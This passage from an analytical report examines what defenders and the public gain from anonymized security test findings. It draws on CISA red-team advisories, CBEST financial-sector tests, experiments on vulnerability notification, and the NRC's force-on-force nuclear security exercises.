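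CISA may also have applied the "valid accounts" label differently over time. Its examples in the 2020 edition were passwords written into web application code, default passwords, and account details posted publicly. By 2023, it also mentioned cracking scrambled passwords, which a tester usually obtains only after reaching the internal network. A broader definition would have increased the share even if security had stayed the same.

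CISA's earlier figures do not support a trend it describes in its fiscal 2023 analysis. The analysis writes that assessors had previously used valid accounts mainly to get in, but now also found opportunities to use them to evade defenses and gain more privileges. In fiscal 2021, valid accounts already made up 25% of successes in evading defenses and 47% in gaining more privileges, compared with 14% and 45% in fiscal 2023.

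Valid accounts and phishing rank near the top of CISA's series every year, even as the pool of organizations and CISA's counting method change. This is decent evidence that both are common ways to break into American organizations, but it doesn't show whether either is becoming more or less common.

### Ten common misconfigurations

In October 2023, CISA published a broader kind of summary together with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps defend military networks. NSA and CISA (2023) listed the ten most common misconfigurations, meaning unsafe settings and practices, that their teams had found in large organizations:

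1. Default configurations of software and applications
2. Poor separation of ordinary users' and administrators' rights
3. Too little monitoring of the internal network
4. No division of the network into separate segments
5. Poor patching
6. Ways around access controls
7. Weak or badly configured multifactor authentication
8. Loose permissions on shared drives and services
9. Poor handling of passwords
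10. No restrictions on which programs can run

The agencies call the numbered list "non-prioritized", so default configurations are not necessarily more common or more dangerous than unrestricted programs. The agencies also give no percentages, so the list shows only that all ten problems are common.

The list draws on more material than the RVA analyses do. CISA's testing teams alone had assessed over 1,000 "network enclaves", or parts of networks, and the list also uses the NSA's assessments and both agencies' investigations of real intrusions. The number of organizations is probably smaller than 1,000, since one organization can have several enclaves. Mixing these sources helps because organizations that called for help after an attack did not select themselves in the same way as those that volunteered for a test. But the agencies do not separate the sources, so readers cannot check whether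 real intruders and government testers exploited the same weaknesses.

The misconfiguration list's explanations are more useful than its order. They describe what the organization had left open, while an ATT&CK label such as "Valid Accounts" describes what the attacker did. For example, the entry on default configurations explains that organizations sometimes store a powerful account on a printer so that staff can scan documents to a shared drive. An intruder who knows the printer's factory password can use that account to take over the whole Windows network.

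The same entry describes certificate services that let ordinary users request a certificate in someone else's name. Nearly three years after the list came out, CISA's team used this flaw against Organization A, the government services body in the August 2026 advisory. Organization A had also left default passwords on a web application. These problems still existed in at least one organization, though one case is not enough to tell whether readers generally act on such lists.

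Many of the assessments behind the list were of Windows networks, and most of its detailed advice is about Microsoft products, though the title does not indicate this. The agencies write that other systems have similar problems, but an organization that runs mostly Linux servers would have to work out for itself which advice applies.

### Tests of supervised financial firms

The United Kingdom also has a pooled publication, based on tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms under a program called CBEST. Accredited private companies test each firm's live systems by imitating the attackers most likely to threaten it, using intelligence that specialists have gathered beforehand. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the program has been part of the financial regulators' supervisory toolkit since 2014.

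For years, UK regulators shared CBEST results only with participating firms. They released the findings more widely in 2023, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The regulators say in the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) that they want the whole UK financial sector to benefit from the lessons.

The latest edition, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), covers 13 assessments. The testers achieved 469 "successful tactics", or about 36 per assessment. The regulators group the weaknesses into five areas: system and data security, identity and access control, detection and response, network segmentation, and staff culture. The detailed findings resemble CISA's. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, administrator accounts had too many privileges, and poorly tuned monitoring missed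 attacks in their early stages. Some help desks gave callers access with little or no identity check.

This edition is the first to relate the findings to ATT&CK, but it gives no percentages for individual techniques. For example, the regulators write that firms with weak password controls were "more likely" to have accounts compromised, but don't say how many firms had weak controls or how many of those were compromised. With only 13 firms, a difference would have to be very large to mean much. Percentages could also make individual firms identifiable, since each firm is almost 8% of the pool.

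CBEST's main advantage is that regulators use it to supervise firms whose failure could endanger the financial system, so the results depend less on which firms volunteer. These firms presumably spend heavily on security, yet they have some of the same weaknesses as the organizations that volunteer for CISA's assessments. This makes it less likely that those weaknesses are peculiar to organizations that ask for help, but it does not show that they are equally common in both groups.

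Firms also go through CBEST more than once, so the regulators could avoid the problem of a changing pool by following the same firms over time. They have not published such a comparison, and one of their recommendations would complicate it. They urge firms to change testing companies between assessments, because different testers use different methods and find different things. That probably improves the tests, but if a firm does better the second time, the reason may be improved defenses or a weaker tester.

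The regulators also collected firms' ratings of their own threat intelligence, meaning how well they gather and use information about likely attackers. On average, firms rated themselves above their targets in every category, and they rated planning lowest. These self-ratings can show what firms think they are good at, but they are much weaker evidence of how good the firms are.

### The 2026 cuts to CISA's assessments

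CISA also used to collect a lot of questionnaire data, but in August 2026 it retired six of its free assessments: the Cyber Resilience Review, the Cyber Resilience Essentials survey, the Ransomware Risk Assessment, the Incident Management Review, the External Dependencies Management Assessment and the Cyber Infrastructure Survey. In each, a regional adviser questioned the organization's staff and used a CISA software tool to produce a report with recommendations. None of the six was a red team test, or even an RVA, and none involved trying to break in.

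At a meeting on August 25, the day CISA published its "A Tale of Two SOCs" advisory, an agency official told regional employees to stop performing these assessments, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By then, CISA had lost about a third of its staff. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the agency was removing redundant assessments and would direct organizations to its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a set of recommended practices with its own questionnaire.

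Butera also said that the change would improve how data is collected and compared nationwide. That may be true, since CISA could compare thousands of organizations that answer one short questionnaire more easily than a few hundred that answer six long ones. But Jeff Greene, who used to run CISA's Cybersecurity Division, argued that the two tools serve different purposes, because the retired assessments measured where an organization stood, while the performance goals help it decide where to focus. Unlike an online form, an adviser can also ask for an explanation when an answer sounds too good.

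The most direct loss is of data the public rarely saw. The Cybersecurity Division processed the questionnaire results and gave regional staff comparisons that helped them understand national trends. Organizations can still run the old assessments themselves with earlier versions of the software, but CISA will not necessarily receive the answers. Even if the new questionnaire works well, its results will not be directly comparable with the old ones, so CISA will have trouble telling whether organizations have improved since 2026.

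The effect on the RVA analyses is less certain. RVAs were not among the retired assessments, and the August 2026 cuts came too late to explain why no fiscal 2024 edition had appeared by October 2025. The earlier staff losses might explain the missing edition, but there is no direct evidence of this. With fewer people, CISA might conduct fewer tests, spend less time recording each one, or not write the analysis.

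The cuts could also change who asks for a test. Regional advisers told local officials and infrastructure operators about CISA's services, and many small utilities may have heard of the tests that way. If fewer advisers visit them, the organizations tested may shift toward larger ones that already follow CISA's announcements. The next analysis could then show better security across the country mainly because the weakest organizations were no longer included.

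## What network defenders gain from anonymized findings

CISA publishes anonymized findings so that organizations it has never tested can learn from them. For that to work, four things have to be true:

1. Other organizations have the same weakness.
2. Their defenders recognize it in their own networks.
3. The defenders can fix it, and do.
4. The publication helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

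There is good evidence that the weaknesses are common. The evidence on the other points is weaker and comes mostly from studies of direct warnings or software patching, which only partly resemble red-team advisories.

### How common the weaknesses are

CISA keeps finding the same weaknesses. The defenders in the test described by CISA (2023) noticed nothing, and neither did Organization A's in 2026. CISA's team found readable passwords in the November 2024 test and at both organizations in 2026. The certificate flaw at Organization A was already on the 2023 list from NSA and CISA.

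However, the same agency did much of this testing. Testers who always search shared folders for passwords will often find some, and rarely report weaknesses they don't look for. The repeated findings are good evidence that the reported weaknesses are common, but other weaknesses may matter more.

Other testers and inspectors have found similar problems. Private testing companies found spreadsheets of passwords at British financial firms. ASIS International's *EPA Issues Another Urgent Alert on Cyber Vulnerabilities of U.S. Water Supply* reported that more than 70% of the water utilities the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected in the previous year fell short of the standards. Utilities don't have to volunteer to be inspected, so self-selection probably skews this figure less than it skews CISA's. But a utility can fail an inspection without having any of the weaknesses in CISA's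 advisories.

How common a weakness is also depends on how broadly CISA describes it. "Poor patching" applies to almost everyone but doesn't tell a defender what to fix. A web shell left over from earlier security testing is so specific that few readers will have one. The certificate flaw is a more useful finding because it is common and an administrator can check for it directly. According to Paganini, CISA named the exact certificate setting to disable. It also advised setting the number of computers an ordinary user may register to zero, unless the organization needs the feature.

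### Whether readers recognize the problem as their own

Checking a setting is much easier than finding out that the security staff would ignore a real alert. CISA described the large organization in its 2023 advisory as mature, and its managers could easily have read about another organization's unanswered alarms without suspecting they had the same problem.

Naming an anonymized organization's sector seems to help defenders. WaterISAC's August 2026 notice about "A Tale of Two SOCs" included an analyst's comment addressed to the "small, stretched teams" common at water utilities. The analyst wrote that Organization B did well because of how its defenders worked, "not because of a bigger budget".

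The technical advice would have been the same without the sector label, but WaterISAC could not have told its members that a water utility had caught a government red team within minutes. The label probably matters most for motivation, because a manager who thinks good detection is only for banks will find it harder to dismiss the example of another utility.

CISA's November 2024 advisory did not identify the organization's sector. When it came out, WaterISAC relayed the three main lessons: the organization had relied too heavily on detection software on individual machines, its staff needed more training and resources, and its leaders had underestimated a known risk. WaterISAC added nothing specific to water, although water utilities also run industrial equipment.

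Two notices are weak evidence that the label made the difference. WaterISAC posted the 2024 notice on the day the advisory came out and the 2026 notice two days after publication, so its analyst may have had more time to write the second. Attacks on water utilities were also in the news in 2026, and an industry body may like to write about a member of its industry that did well.

Readers can also infer too much from a label. WaterISAC gave no figures for Organization B's budget or size, so a utility with two IT employees can't tell how closely it resembles the one in the advisory.

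Defenders can also test their own networks without first judging how closely they resemble the anonymized organization's. A day after the November 2024 advisory, AttackIQ, which sells attack-simulation software, published *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-326A)* (2024), which matched CISA's account to 11 ready-made simulations. One creates a new administrator account, for example, and another sends data out of the network. Customers who run them learn whether their own defenses react.

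The simulations cover only part of the case. None of them reproduces the break-in through the web server, and AttackIQ noted that CISA had withheld some technical details because the organization was sensitive. Software also cannot simulate managers who accept a risk after their staff warned them about it.

### What organizations do after a direct warning

A defender who recognizes a weakness may still not fix it. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers scan the internet for vulnerable machines, warn some of the operators, and scan again to see who has fixed the problem.

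*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested warnings about three problems: industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet, firewalls that blocked traffic under IPv4 but let it through under IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, and servers that criminals were using to amplify attacks that flood a victim with traffic.

The researchers emailed some operators directly. For others, they sent the list of machines to a national computer emergency team or to US-CERT, the American team that is now part of CISA, and asked it to pass the information on. They did not warn a control group until the end of the experiment. In the firewall case, they used the weeks before the warnings for comparison instead. The table gives the share of operators that had fixed at least one machine after two days.

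| Recipient of the warning | IPv6 firewalls | Industrial control systems |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, by detailed email | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| A national emergency team | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| US-CERT | 1.4% | 1.0% |

After two weeks, operators who had received a detailed email were 2.4 times as likely as the control group to have fixed a firewall, and three times as likely to have fixed a control system. But even the best method got at most 18% of operators to act, and many of those fixed only some of their machines. A second email made no difference, and no kind of warning had a significant effect on whether operators fixed the servers used for flooding attacks.

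Operators in the US-CERT group did no better than operators who received no warning. The researchers suspected that US-CERT had not forwarded the lists, so this result probably has more to do with delivery than with how operators respond to a government warning.

Li and colleagues also linked some of their emails to a web page that explained the problem. About 17% of recipients visited it, and no more than 40% of those fixed anything. These visitors were interested enough to read more and already had a list of their own vulnerable machines, whereas readers of a CISA advisory get the explanation but no such list.

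An earlier experiment Li also worked on shows why the list matters. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, received worldwide publicity in April 2014. Many operators patched their servers within days, but progress then slowed. Three weeks after the announcement, the researchers emailed a random half of the operators who still had vulnerable machines. Eight days later, 39.5% of them had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of those the researchers had not yet emailed.

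All seventeen operators who answered a survey had already known about Heartbleed and done some repairs. They most often said that they did not directly control the machines that were still vulnerable, or that their own scans had missed them. Seventeen volunteers are a small sample, but their answers suggest that operators had learned about the flaw from publicity without learning where they still had it.

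Later experiments had mixed results. In *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024), researchers warned the people responsible for websites where scammers had planted PDF files. About 30% of the files disappeared in the warned group, compared with 6% in the control group. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran an experiment on more than 24,000 domains to find out why the vast majority of systems had stayed unpatched after earlier warnings. In *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues studied the much harsher measure of quarantining a vulnerable machine until its owner repaired it.

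*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) reports the best results. It describes campaigns in 2017 and 2018 against a flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses. The researchers worked through national emergency teams, a channel that had produced poor results in 2016. Three campaigns led to repairs for 98% of the vulnerable domains and 54% of the vulnerable name servers.

In the second campaign, the researchers emailed 168 national teams and linked to a website with aggregate statistics, so that each team could compare its progress with the others'. This may have motivated some teams. But the researchers contacted every national team with vulnerable machines in its country, so they had no unwarned group for comparison and couldn't measure how much the emails or the statistics contributed.

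All of these experiments tested direct warnings. An anonymized advisory probably has less effect on each reader, because readers cannot learn from it whether they have the problem. But it can reach many more organizations and cover weaknesses inside a network that no outside scan would find.

### A direct approach to water utilities

One case from the water industry compares well with the experiments. In October 2024, the security company Censys found nearly 400 control screens of American water facilities on the public internet. According to Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow*, anyone with a browser could operate 40 of them and watch another 264. Censys doubted that utilities would respond well to an email from strangers, so it gave the list to the EPA and the software's manufacturer.

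Utilities had secured 24% of the exposed systems after nine days and 58% after about a month. By May 2025, fewer than 20 of the roughly 300 systems were still exposed. CISA (2024) and EPA also published a general fact sheet about exposed control screens in December 2024. It may have contributed to the later repairs but came too late to explain the first 58%.

This effort also had no control group, and some utilities might have secured their screens anyway. But 58% in a month is far better than most email campaigns achieve. Unlike a public advisory, the request came with a regulator's authority, and the manufacturer helped its customers make the change.

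General warnings to the same industry are harder to judge. On April 7, 2026, EPA (2026), the FBI, CISA and NSA warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were attacking industrial equipment at water systems. In July, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Many had controllers connected directly to a cellular modem.

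The warning did not get everyone to disconnect their equipment, but it may still have worked for some utilities. The water sector has tens of thousands of them, and the July figure excludes any that disconnected their controllers in April, because attackers could no longer find those controllers.

### How quickly organizations act on public information

CISA also keeps a public catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. It is easier to act on than a red-team advisory because each entry identifies a particular software flaw that attackers are already using.

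Even so, organizations struggle to keep up. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reported on data that Verizon had collected from more than 13,000 organizations for its annual data breach study. These organizations fully repaired only 26% of the cataloged flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes the decline to volume. Abbasi works at Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with repair records. In those records, instances of cataloged flaws rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year. Defenders repaired more of them than ever, but 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27%. Qualys has a commercial interest in Abbasi's conclusion that defenders need more automation, but it is plausible that defenders who read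 a CISA advisory already have more urgent work than they can finish.

Some of the fixes in the red-team advisories take less work than patching. Setting the computer registration quota to zero changes one central setting, while a patch may have to reach thousands of machines. Others take much more work, such as CISA's recommendation to give device-management software the same protection as domain controllers, which could change how every administrator in a large organization works. An average repair rate across an advisory's recommendations would therefore mean little.

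*I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) argues that owners of industrial control systems can rarely follow the usual advice to patch promptly. They have to compare CISA's catalog with manufacturers' notices and look for workarounds, but no comprehensive worldwide database of those notices exists.

The most encouraging figure comes from CISA's January 2025 study of its vulnerability scanning service, which found that average repair times halved over two years. The study cannot show that advisories caused the improvement, because every organization in it also received direct warnings in the form of scan results for its own machines. The scans cover internet-facing machines, while most of the advice in the red-team advisories concerns settings inside the network. The study also had no comparable group outside the service, and many of the organizations had joined during the two years.

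An earlier analysis, CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, avoided the problem of newcomers by following nearly 3,500 organizations that had enrolled in the scanning service before April 2022. It found progress on two of the agency's recommended practices. But these organizations also received their scan results, so the analysis can't separate the effect of public advice from that of the service.

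CISA could test its advisories more directly. More organizations ask for its assessments than it can serve, so some have to wait. It could send a random half of those waiting an advisory with instructions for checking for the certificate flaw, then record during the assessments how many in each half still had it. The effect would probably be smaller on organizations that hadn't asked for help, but the test would still provide much better evidence than repair times from a scanning service.

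### What attackers gain

Attackers can read the advisories too. CISA said its November 2024 advisory contained "comprehensive technical details", which an inexperienced criminal could use to learn professionals' methods.

The usual reply to the concern that published findings help attackers is that the methods are already public. CISA labels them with codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attack techniques that anyone can read, and its team used a modified version of Rubeus, a freely available tool for attacking Windows log-ins. This is a good reply where methods are concerned, since a capable criminal group will not learn much from reading that phishing succeeded.

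CISA's findings about defenders can also help attackers. For example, CISA remarked that nobody seems to use Microsoft's control for program log-ins. This is a good reason for defenders to turn the control on, but attackers can also infer that stolen program credentials will probably work. Experienced attackers may have noticed this already, but others will save some time by learning it from CISA.

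The reply fails when many organizations have not yet repaired a newly disclosed flaw. Stock and colleagues cite a 2014 flaw in Drupal, a program for running websites. Attackers used it to install back doors on thousands of machines within seven hours of its disclosure, before most defenders could realistically react.

Waiting a year before publishing protects the assessed organization, but other organizations with the same weakness may learn about it at the same time as attackers. Those organizations may also have less time to react than they used to. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that Verizon's latest data predates the surge in attackers' use of AI to find vulnerabilities.

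An unusual weakness is also a poor candidate for publication. If only three utilities use a certain remote-access system, CISA could call them instead of publishing an advisory, which can help only those three and would show attackers a method that may not be in any catalog.

The more defenders act on an advisory, the more it can help attackers and still reduce break-ins overall. Suppose 600 organizations have a weakness and 6% of them fix it because of an advisory, leaving 564. If every organization with the weakness is equally likely to suffer a break-in, the advisory reduces the expected number of break-ins only if it raises that likelihood by less than about 6.4% (600 / 564 ≈ 1.064). In general, if a share *f* of the vulnerable organizations fix the weakness, the likelihood for the rest can rise by a factor of up to 1 / (1 − *f*) before the advisory does more harm than good.

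Repair rates were low in most of the experiments, so even modest help to attackers could cancel out the benefit of publication. This calculation somewhat understates the value of publication, because a repair can last for years, while attackers would probably have soon learned the method elsewhere. Publishing a well-known method may give attackers almost no help, in which case even a 6% repair rate makes it worthwhile. CISA would need much better evidence that defenders will act quickly to justify publishing a new method.

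### Removing the name and removing the context

Defenders usually lose little when CISA removes the organization's name, since an unsafe certificate setting works the same way everywhere. Naming the organization might pressure it to fix its problems but would do little for defenders elsewhere.

The main exceptions are organizations connected to the one CISA tested. A partner like the one CISA's team reached through a federal agency would want to know the name, but a private warning would be enough. Anonymity also prevents other utilities from calling Organization B to ask how it set up its alerts, although CISA could pass on their questions.

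Defenders often lose much more when a report removes context, such as the name of the web product in the 2024 advisory or staff numbers. A utility with three security employees needs to know how many people Organization B had on duty, and how many alerts they received that day, to judge whether it could disconnect a machine in two minutes.

Some of this context would help readers guess which organization CISA had tested, so CISA can't publish all of it. But it could give staffing and alert numbers in broad ranges. A range such as "between five and ten security staff" would help a small utility judge whether the example applies to it, and would probably fit many organizations.

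## What the public can learn when no organization is named

A water utility's customers have little use for certificate settings, because they don't run its network. They may want other things from a published test:

- Sector knowledge: how well an industry as a whole defends itself, which matters most to legislators.
- Assurance: whether they can trust one organization in particular, such as their own utility.
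- Accountability: the means to make someone answer for a bad result, for instance by voting, complaining or taking their business elsewhere.

The public can learn very little from "A Tale of Two SOCs". It gives customers no assurance about their own utility, and if Organization A is a city government, its voters don't know they have reason to complain. The result from one water utility also can't be used to estimate how many of the tens of thousands of others would do as well. Legislators do learn that a water utility can disconnect infected machines within 20 minutes, which would be useful if the industry claimed it couldn't meet a requirement to do so.

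CISA's yearly RVA analyses come closer to sector knowledge, but they pool volunteers from many sectors.

Anonymized findings can help the public hold the agency that publishes them to account. Even without knowing Organization A's name, Congress can ask CISA whether its earlier warning about the certificate flaw did any good.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes anonymous totals that are much more informative. It regulates the country's nuclear power plants, many of them privately owned, and tests their security with simulated armed assaults called force-on-force exercises. These test guards and barriers rather than computer networks, but the NRC faces the same choice about what to publish.

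Inspectors first spend a week at the plant, studying its defenses and running drills on a model of the site. They then write attack scenarios with advice from US Special Operations Command. The attackers try to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. Over the next two weeks, the mock attackers rehearse, and plant staff can object to anything they consider unrealistic, according to an NRC background paper. During the exercise, both sides use laser equipment and blank-firing weapons, while a separate shift of guards protects the real plant.

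The NRC's latest *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 2025. The NRC inspected 17 power plants and one facility that handles highly enriched uranium, and planned two exercises at each.

| Outcome | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the protective strategy successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of a target set but not all of it | 1 |
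| Ineffective | The protective strategy failed | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much to judge it | 0 |
| Canceled | Bad weather, or the lapse in government funding | 3 |

Sites failed two of the 33 completed exercises, or 6%. If the two failures happened at different sites, 11% of the sites failed at least once. NRC doesn't say in the public version whether they did, but it gives Congress more details in a nonpublic enclosure.

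Readers also need to know that a passing result shows how guards perform when they are prepared, which is probably better than how they would perform on an ordinary night. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO 2008), a watchdog group, complained that plants learned of a test six to eight months ahead and chose which guards would take part. The guards also knew to within two or three hours when the mock attack would come. Even now, a plant that has just hosted a week of planning knows that an attack is coming. CISA's tests, by contrast, surprise most of the security staff.

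The industry also supplies the mock attackers. Its lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), manages one of the two teams, and two power companies manage the other. NRC oversees both teams to prevent conflicts of interest, but a reader of the totals cannot check how hard the attackers tried.

### What testing every plant adds

Since 2005, federal law has required an exercise at each plant at least once every three years, so plants with weak security cannot stay out of the totals by declining a test. This removes the main problem with results from voluntary testing.

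Compulsory tests also let the public compare the same plants over time. NRC completed one three-year cycle in 2022 and another in 2025, and recorded three ineffective exercises in each. These numbers may be too small to show a modest improvement or decline, and the pandemic disrupted some of the earlier tests. But a change in which plants NRC tested would be unlikely to explain a large change in the total, whereas CISA's figures could change because it tested different organizations.

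A complete count even provides a little assurance about individual plants. At about 18 inspections a year, a cycle covers roughly 54 sites, and no more than three of them had an ineffective exercise in the latest cycle. Neighbors who know nothing else about their plant can put the chance that it had one at no more than about one in 18.

In some years the public can infer something about a particular plant's results. The NRC recorded no ineffective exercises in 2024, so anyone who knows that a plant completed its two exercises that year knows that neither was ineffective. But if CISA reported that every volunteer had passed, customers of organizations that hadn't volunteered would learn nothing about those organizations.

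Legislators can also use the totals to judge an entire program. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) describes an earlier series of mock attacks. By 1998, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the attackers had achieved a simulated meltdown at 27 (47%) of those tested. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says security has improved significantly since then and that five to ten percent of plants now fail each year. The older tests had different rules, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

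Regular testing is less useful if the inspectors change their methods. NRC's wider security inspections, which also cover areas such as access control and cybersecurity, produced 64 findings in 2025, 48% fewer than the year before, though the number of inspections fell by only 10%. NRC attributes the drop both to fewer problems in several areas, including cybersecurity, and to a change in its inspection style. In June 2025, it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items in each area unless a plant performed poorly. Readers can't tell from the total how much of the decline comes from better security and how much from less checking.

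### How NRC came to withhold the names

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, NRC published security ratings for each plant on its website, where people could compare their local plant with others (NRC 2008). The ratings were colors, from green for a problem of very low significance, through white and yellow, to red. In 2002, anyone could see that Vermont Yankee had a yellow security finding.

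When the NRC designed the ratings, it had considered whether publishing them could help attackers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Comments on Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency* (2008), the NRC concluded that the ratings were safe to publish, took them offline after the attacks, then reviewed them again and put them back.

In 2004 the commissioners reversed that decision, and NRC (2004) announced that it would no longer publish its security inspection results. Replying to letters of protest, NRC (2004) argued that terrorists could use even color-coded findings to identify plants with weaknesses. It promised a public report with general information and no site-specific details, and Congress required an annual report the following year.

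The Union of Concerned Scientists suspected that the commissioners had another motive, which was to avoid bad publicity. NRC was about to resume full mock attacks, and plants had often failed them before 2001. The group offered no direct evidence. NRC said it had spent many months weighing openness against security.

NRC soon relaxed the policy a little. Its staff set out several options in *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2006). One was to publish a standard letter for each plant that would neither confirm nor deny that inspectors had found anything. The staff preferred a letter that disclosed whether there had been findings and confirmed that the plant had corrected them or taken temporary measures. They expected this to give plants another incentive to improve. NRC (2006) adopted the staff's preferred option.

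After asking for public comments and holding four meetings, NRC staff reported in *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (2008) that people most wanted to know how plants performed overall and in force-on-force exercises. The staff proposed that the annual report name the sites with security findings and give the general area and color of each finding. The 2025 annual report still doesn't identify the sites where exercises were ineffective.

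People who live near a plant can now look up its inspection letters and see whether it has any security findings above green. But every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led to a green finding, so a plant whose guards failed to stop a simulated meltdown gets the same color as one with a minor lapse.

### What the critics wanted

POGO asked what residents of Westchester County, New York, who were worried about the nearby Indian Point plant, could learn from a report that didn't name it. They could learn how the industry had done, but not whether to press their own plant's owner for changes. POGO wanted the NRC to publish the result of each failed exercise, the reasons for the failure and the repairs, without revealing any current weakness.

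POGO also argued that publicity about one plant improves others. After films of sleeping guards at Peach Bottom became public, one plant operator told staff to watch for inattentive guards "because we don't want a Peach Bottom here". This is a single anecdote from a group that campaigns for disclosure. It also concerns misconduct that anyone can understand, and a failure in a complicated exercise might get less attention.

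The Union of Concerned Scientists made a similar argument about investors, who followed NRC's public safety ratings and sometimes lowered their expectations for a company whose ratings worsened. The group argued that NRC had protected poor performers from that pressure by hiding the security ratings.

It also found that the companies disagreed about what was sensitive. In 2007, the NRC publicly asked all of them the same five questions about whether their guards stayed attentive. Exelon published all its answers, while the Tennessee Valley Authority kept its entire response secret, including the cover letter, so at least one of them misjudged what was safe to publish.

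Some of the group's requests didn't require naming anyone. At the time, the NRC combined three years of exercise results into one total, so readers couldn't tell whether ten findings came mostly in the first year or the last. Yearly figures would show whether the industry was improving without helping attackers choose a plant. The 2025 report includes a chart of ineffective exercises by year.

### The end of "effective" and "ineffective"

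That chart may not continue for long. NRC staff proposed in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) to stop labeling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", and to stop treating a failed exercise as a violation in itself. They argued that simulations and time-outs can distort an exercise, and that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over the scenarios. Plants would still have to correct the weaknesses they found. The staff acknowledged that the annual report's format would have to change, because NRC would no longer determine formal outcomes.

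The commissioners agreed in April 2026, and NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) approved a new description of outcomes that would focus on learning and correcting weaknesses. It also kept NRC-run exercises at one per inspection. After the current cycle ends in 2028, plants will run the exercises themselves while NRC observes. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) described the change as a phaseout of NRC-led drills.

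The NRC defends the changes as a better use of resources. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the revised inspections keep the program's goals at about half the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* quotes Lyman calling the replacement "a stage-managed event". He objects that companies running their own tests will have too many opportunities to make sure their guards win.

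NRC's complaint about the labels has some merit, since a plant that expects a public failure has reason to argue over every detail of the scenario. But the public will lose a lot without a count of failures, because readers will be unable to compare the next cycle with the last two and will find it harder to judge the nuclear industry even as a whole. The staff estimated that dropping the formal findings would save about two hours of paperwork per case.

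### Whether naming changes behavior

The best evidence on naming comes from hospitals and workplaces. Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, studied a report that compared 24 Wisconsin hospitals by name. They randomly assigned nearly 100 other hospitals in the state to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report, then asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve.

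Hospitals in the public report were doing more to improve, especially in areas where they had scored poorly, such as obstetrics. This is relevant to CISA, which already gives a private report to each organization it tests. The result suggests that a public report would prompt some improvements that a private one does not.

The comparison has a weakness, however, because the researchers assigned only the private reports at random. The public report covered a particular region, where hospitals may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their efforts. Hospitals could also exaggerate those efforts, although a 2005 follow-up found better results in obstetrics too. It found no sign that the public report had reduced poorly rated hospitals' market share, so they may have been protecting their reputations more than their sales.

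Naming one organization can also affect others. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, began issuing press releases about violators. According to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*, OSHA required a press release for every fine of at least $40,000 and sent it to local media and trade publications.

The threshold created something close to an experiment, because a workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA publicized only the first. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used such a cutoff to study how a press release affected other workplaces, and found that they complied better with the rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

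This is stronger evidence than the hospital survey because it uses injury figures, and employers can't reduce injuries merely by describing themselves more favorably. Johnson also found signs that employers reacted because they wanted to avoid costly responses from their workers. A summary by the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect.

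Some of this probably applies to security. If CISA publicly named a water utility that had ignored thousands of alarms, managers at other water utilities would notice and might check their own alarms. But a utility's customers are in a weaker position to apply pressure than workers, who have a direct interest in a safe workplace and can often see the hazards. Customers can't see the utility's network, and most can't switch to another supplier.

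A bigger difference is that OSHA's press releases followed inspections that took place whether or not employers requested them. The hospitals couldn't avoid measurement either, because the public report used existing records. If CISA named the organizations it tested, a utility that feared embarrassment could fix its network, but it would be much easier not to request a test. The OSHA result is therefore better evidence for naming nuclear plants than for naming organizations that volunteer for CISA's tests.

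Publicizing a weak network might help someone break in, a risk that doesn't arise from publicizing a workplace hazard like a missing guardrail. Neither study measured this kind of harm. Security also lacks a good equivalent of the injury count, since organizations may never discover that an intruder copied their data. Even if CISA started naming organizations, it would have trouble finding out whether security had improved.

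### The case for leaving names out

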